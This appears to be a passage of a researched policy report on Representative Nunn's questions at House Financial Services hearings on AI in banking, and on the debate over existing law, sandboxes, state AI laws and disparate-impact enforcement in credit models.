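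Nunn was not on either subcommittee. American Banker's *House Republicans call for 'cross-Congress' effort on financial fraud* reported no questions from him in September, and its account of the March hearing mentioned him only as the sponsor of the GUARD and TRAPS Acts.

In his statements promoting his fraud bills, Nunn does not address whether banks should reimburse victims of authorized payment scams. The closest he has come to a position is co-leading the STOP Senior Fraud Act, which would shield a bank from liability if it decides in good faith not to stop a payment. The bill would keep state and local laws that give older customers more protection, so some victims might still have a claim under those laws.

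## How far federal regulators should oversee AI in banking and lending

Nunn questioned regulators about AI on March 26, 2026, at an AI subcommittee hearing on how agencies keep pace with technology. The witnesses were senior supervisors Randall Guynn of the Federal Reserve, Jay Gallagher of the OCC, Ryan Billingsley of the FDIC and Amanda Parkhill of the NCUA. Nimitz Tech's *No Cop on the Beat* (2026), a newsletter summary of the hearing, paraphrases five questions from Nunn.

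He first asked whether the federal government could carry out a coordinated AI strategy to address risks to the financial system. All four said it could. He then asked which tools the OCC had for helping small banks spot AI-enabled fraud. The summary of Gallagher's answer includes no specific tools. He said the OCC was collecting feedback from the industry and removing policy barriers so that banks could test and deploy their own solutions.

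Nunn also asked about updating model risk guidance, the regulators' advice on how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on. Gallagher said the OCC was reviewing it with the other agencies. Billingsley said examinations and monitoring could detect foreign AI threats inside banking systems, though not always immediately, and that closer work between agencies would speed up the response. Nunn last asked whether direction from Congress would help close the gaps, and Guynn said it would encourage agencies to coordinate.

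Most of these questions follow the AI PLAN Act's outline. Officials are unlikely to tell a bill's sponsor that the government cannot coordinate, so their agreement is weak evidence that it can. The answer on small banks is more informative. Removing barriers helps a bank that already has a good fraud tool in mind but does little for a bank that cannot afford one.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised a similar gap in cybersecurity when the agency heads testified in June 2026. According to Rev's transcript, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Hearing*, he said that Anthropic had given large companies, including the biggest US banks, early access to Mythos, an AI model that excels at finding software flaws. They could then fix their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. Foster worried that small banks had not had the same chance. None of the four officials would disclose who had access,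 but Comptroller Jonathan Gould said he shared the concern and wanted to focus on the service providers that small banks depend on.

Nunn used his own five minutes in June to praise the regulators for "refocusing supervision on real risk" and tailoring rules to a bank's size, and to discuss anti-money-laundering reports. He said that banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year and that fewer than 1 percent lead to an investigation. He wanted fewer, better reports, and asked the officials to commit to enforcement that reflected this. He did not mention AI, although better monitoring software is one way to improve reporting.

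The accessible record does not show Nunn's questions at the committee's AI hearings in July 2024, September 2025 and December 2025. His AI PLAN Act was on the agenda for the December 2025 hearing.

### The case for existing law

One side in these hearings holds that the law already covers AI because it regulates what lenders do, whatever tools they use. Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told the AI subcommittee that existing legal frameworks had long governed AI in finance (*Written Statement of Daniel S. Gorfine*, 2025). Most speakers at the July 2024 hearing also favored applying existing laws, according to the trade site CoinGeek. Gallagher described the OCC's approach in March 2026 as technology-neutral, meaning that examiners check whether a bank meets the standards, not which technology it uses.

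There are good reasons for this approach. Lenders have used statistical scoring for decades, so a special rule for AI would have to distinguish new models from old credit scores. A rule written around today's software could be out of date within a year or two. Compliance costs also burden small banks more than large ones. Delaying the use of newer models can also hurt borrowers, such as an applicant with no credit history who would have repaid a loan but is rejected by a lender using an older score.

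The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (H.R. 4801, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would go further by creating regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision with some existing rules relaxed. Under the bill, firms could experiment in "AI Innovation Labs" at the financial agencies "without expectation of enforcement actions". French Hill introduced it in July 2025 with fellow Republican Bryan Steil and the Democrats Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer.

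ACA International (2026), a trade group for debt collectors, outlined how the sandbox would work. A financial institution applies to its regulator to test an AI tool for a set period. If the regulator approves, it waives certain regulations during the test, provided the institution keeps to the agreed terms. The institution then reports its findings, which the regulator can use to write permanent policy.

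The committee approved H.R. 4801 by 33 to 19 on May 13, 2026. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and ACA International called the vote strong bipartisan support. But 19 votes against is substantial opposition, especially as nobody voted against the AI PLAN Act at the same markup.

### The case for stronger enforcement

Maxine Waters and Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrats on the full committee and the AI subcommittee, argue that a law is only as effective as the agency enforcing it. At the March 2026 hearing, Lynch said there was "no cop on the beat" because the SEC had dropped most of its cases and the administration had gutted the CFPB. Both objected that Republicans had not invited the CFPB to a hearing on financial innovation. Lynch said he supported innovation and agreed it could widen access to credit, but only with strong consumer protection.

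Waters went further in June, saying that nobody was examining the biggest banks for compliance with consumer protection law and that Americans had filed more complaints about financial abuses in the past 14 months than in the previous 14 years combined. The complaint figure is weak evidence at best, since complaints can also rise because filing has become easier or because companies file them in bulk for customers. Her point about examinations matters more for AI, because customers can notice a wrong charge on a statement but have no way to tell that a model treats people like them worse than others.

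Foster said the administration was cutting supervision and staff at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC. In response to a later question, Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman said the Fed had not reduced its examination staff. She said it had about 4,000 people at its regional banks, which "may be too few". When Joyce Beatty, an Ohio Democrat, asked how staffing affected fair lending examinations, Bowman spoke about overall numbers and the growing complexity of banking.

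Outside witnesses also pressed for safeguards. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution did so in *Recommendations for responsible use of AI in financial services* (September 2025). That December, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen urged the committee to reject large technology companies' efforts to roll back state AI protections. He saw sandboxes as part of the same campaign, because industry groups wanted voluntary or temporary arrangements to replace state laws. He believed Congress had relied on promises from social media companies for years and was about to repeat the mistake.

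### How a credit model can discriminate without using race

Lending is a good test of the two positions because its discrimination law is old and detailed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender can obey the simplest version of that rule by leaving race out of its model, but the results can still differ by race because other information about an applicant may be closely linked to it.

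Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black graduates apply to refinance their student loans, and that 80 in each group would repay. The lender's model doesn't use race, and approves only people who attended colleges where few former students default. If 70 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants went to such colleges, then among those who would have repaid, the lender rejects at least 10 white applicants and at least 40 Black applicants.

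In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student lender, had used a model that counted the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest settled for $2.5 million. In its preview of the December 2025 hearing, Legis1 cited a Massachusetts settlement over AI underwriting and studies that found bias against Black applicants in AI mortgage underwriting. A settlement does not prove the allegations, but the Earnest case shows that the problem can arise in an ordinary loan product.

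Dropping the applicant's college from the model may not fix the problem, because a machine-learning model can pick up much of the same information from an applicant's address, employer and loan balance. If a lender rarely approved people from one neighborhood, it also has few records of whether they repay, so the model's estimates for them will be poor. Witnesses at the September 2025 hearing warned about historical inequities and biased training data, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls*.

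Even so, AI may be no worse than what it replaces. Lenders told the committee's AI Working Group in 2024 that AI had let them approve many more Black and Hispanic applicants than traditional scores would have. A model can do that and still leave a larger gap between groups than necessary. It is more useful to compare the model with others the lender could have built, because several models often predict repayment about equally well but reject different people.

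Nobody has a reliable figure for how common the problem is. Mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race, but federal rules generally bar other lenders from asking, so those lenders have to estimate race from surnames and addresses when they test their models.

### What a rejected applicant learns

A lender that denies a consumer credit generally has 30 days to tell her. It must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the required score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the company that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

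These duties apply whether a loan officer or an AI model makes the decision. They are harder to meet when a model uses hundreds of inputs, because no single rule produced the decision. Lenders use statistical methods to estimate how much each input lowered the applicant's score, then report the inputs that lowered it most as the reasons for the denial. Different methods can produce different reasons for the same denial.

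Even an accurate notice covers only one person's application. The graduate in the example might learn that her college counted against her, but not that the same rule rejected 60 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of white ones. Only the lender, or an examiner with access to its records, can see those rates. The right to an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for supervision, which supports the Democrats' complaint about the CFPB.

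### Which existing law?

The argument for existing law also depends on which parts of it regulators enforce. Discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. "Disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. "Disparate impact" means using a seemingly neutral practice that hurts one group more, without a sufficient business reason or when a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose. The student-loan example is a disparate impact case, as most claims about proxies in a credit model would be.

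The Trump administration has moved away from disparate impact enforcement, which the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority in April 2025. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it. If that reading stands, a lender would still break the act by deliberately using race, or another variable as a stand-in for race, but an accidental proxy would be much harder to challenge under the act.

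This change weakens the claim that existing law is enough. The claim was persuasive when the law covered unintended effects, which are the main risk with a machine-learning model. Supporters of the change answer that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to manage their approval numbers by race, which is itself a form of discrimination. That objection is serious, but it applies to part of the law that was supposed to make new AI rules unnecessary.

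Regulators have eased model risk guidance too. The original 2011 guidance told banks to document how a model works, have someone independent test it and keep checking its results. At the June 2026 hearing, about ten weeks after Nunn's question, Gould reported that the agencies had revised the guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI. He also planned to ask the public what further guidance would help. Lighter paperwork could make AI practical for a small bank, but thin documentation makes it harder for an examiner to find a proxy for a protected trait.

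When Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked in March about AI tools that could reinforce racial bias, Gallagher said the OCC expected banks to make sure their tools complied with the law and checked whether they did. The OCC stopped including disparate impact in those checks in July 2025.

### A resolution both sides could support

The committee has agreed on one general statement on the subject, H. Res. 1007. Steil and Lynch introduced it in January 2026, and the committee approved it 54 to 0 within a week, according to Legilist's *HRES 1007* (2026). Waters and the then chairman, Patrick McHenry, had introduced a similar resolution in December 2024, along with a bill ordering regulators to study AI and propose possible rules.

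H. Res. 1007 would express the opinion of the House and have no legal force. The House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.Res. 1007* (2026), which Steil offered at the markup, states that using AI does not relieve lenders of their duties under anti-discrimination law. It says the committee "must" ensure that regulators enforce existing laws, including those against discrimination, and that any AI framework does not burden smaller firms too heavily. Most of its other points use the softer "should", such as that regulators should assess the effect on innovation before they issue AI rules and that the committee should continue to evaluate state laws.

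Democrats and Republicans can each read their own position into this text. A Democrat who votes to enforce anti-discrimination law may mean to include disparate impact, while a Republican may mean only intentional discrimination. The word "evaluate" could lead to either overriding state AI laws or leaving them alone.

### Sandboxes and state laws

The two sides are closer on sandboxes than the vote on H.R. 4801 suggests. Witnesses in September 2025 supported sandboxes with strong consumer safeguards, PYMNTS reported, and Lynch brought up Singapore's. Deciding which rules a regulator may waive is harder. Relaxing a reporting requirement while a bank tests a fraud detector puts few people at risk. But an applicant whom an experimental credit model rejects is harmed by the experiment, and she may not know she was in one. A sandbox for lending should leave anti-discrimination law and the right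 to an explanation fully in force.

It would also need staff able to judge the tests. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, asked the four supervisors in March whether they had enough expertise. Guynn and Gallagher said their agencies did, and Billingsley said the FDIC had enough resources. Parkhill answered less directly, saying the NCUA had long trained examiners on new technology and was adjusting that training as change sped up. In 2024 several agencies had told the AI Working Group that they struggled to hire technical people.

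State laws matter most for lenders without a bank charter, including some student and online lenders, because they answer mainly to the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and the states. If the CFPB does less, the states do more of the oversight, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Overriding state AI laws at the same time would remove a second check while the first was weakening. The best argument for overriding them is that fifty sets of rules are costly, particularly for a small lender operating in several states. Steil made a related point in March, when he said Congress should give clear direction to reduce fragmentation. A federal standard would address that concern only if someone enforced it.

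### Where Nunn stands on these disputes

Nunn was not one of the four members who introduced H.R. 4801, and the published tally of 33 to 19 does not show how he voted. He did not sponsor H. Res. 1007 either, but neither he nor any other member voted against it in committee.

Nunn's votes on the large tax and spending package of 2025 are the clearest evidence of his positions on the CFPB and state AI laws, but they are poor evidence of his views on either subject alone, because the package also contained tax cuts, border spending and changes to Medicaid. The version he voted for in May would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 to 1. The final law, which he also supported, cut the cap on the CFPB's funding by almost half. His TRAPS Act would give the CFPB a seat on a federal task force on scams, a role that presumes the bureau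 will continue to exist.

In March, Nunn came closest to the dispute over supervision when he asked about model risk guidance. It is unclear from the summary whether he wanted the guidance looser, stricter or just updated. In June, he praised supervision that concentrates on real risk, which fits the regulators' current direction, but he was talking about banking in general. None of his recorded questions at the two hearings dealt with bias in credit models, disparate impact or what lenders should tell the people they reject.
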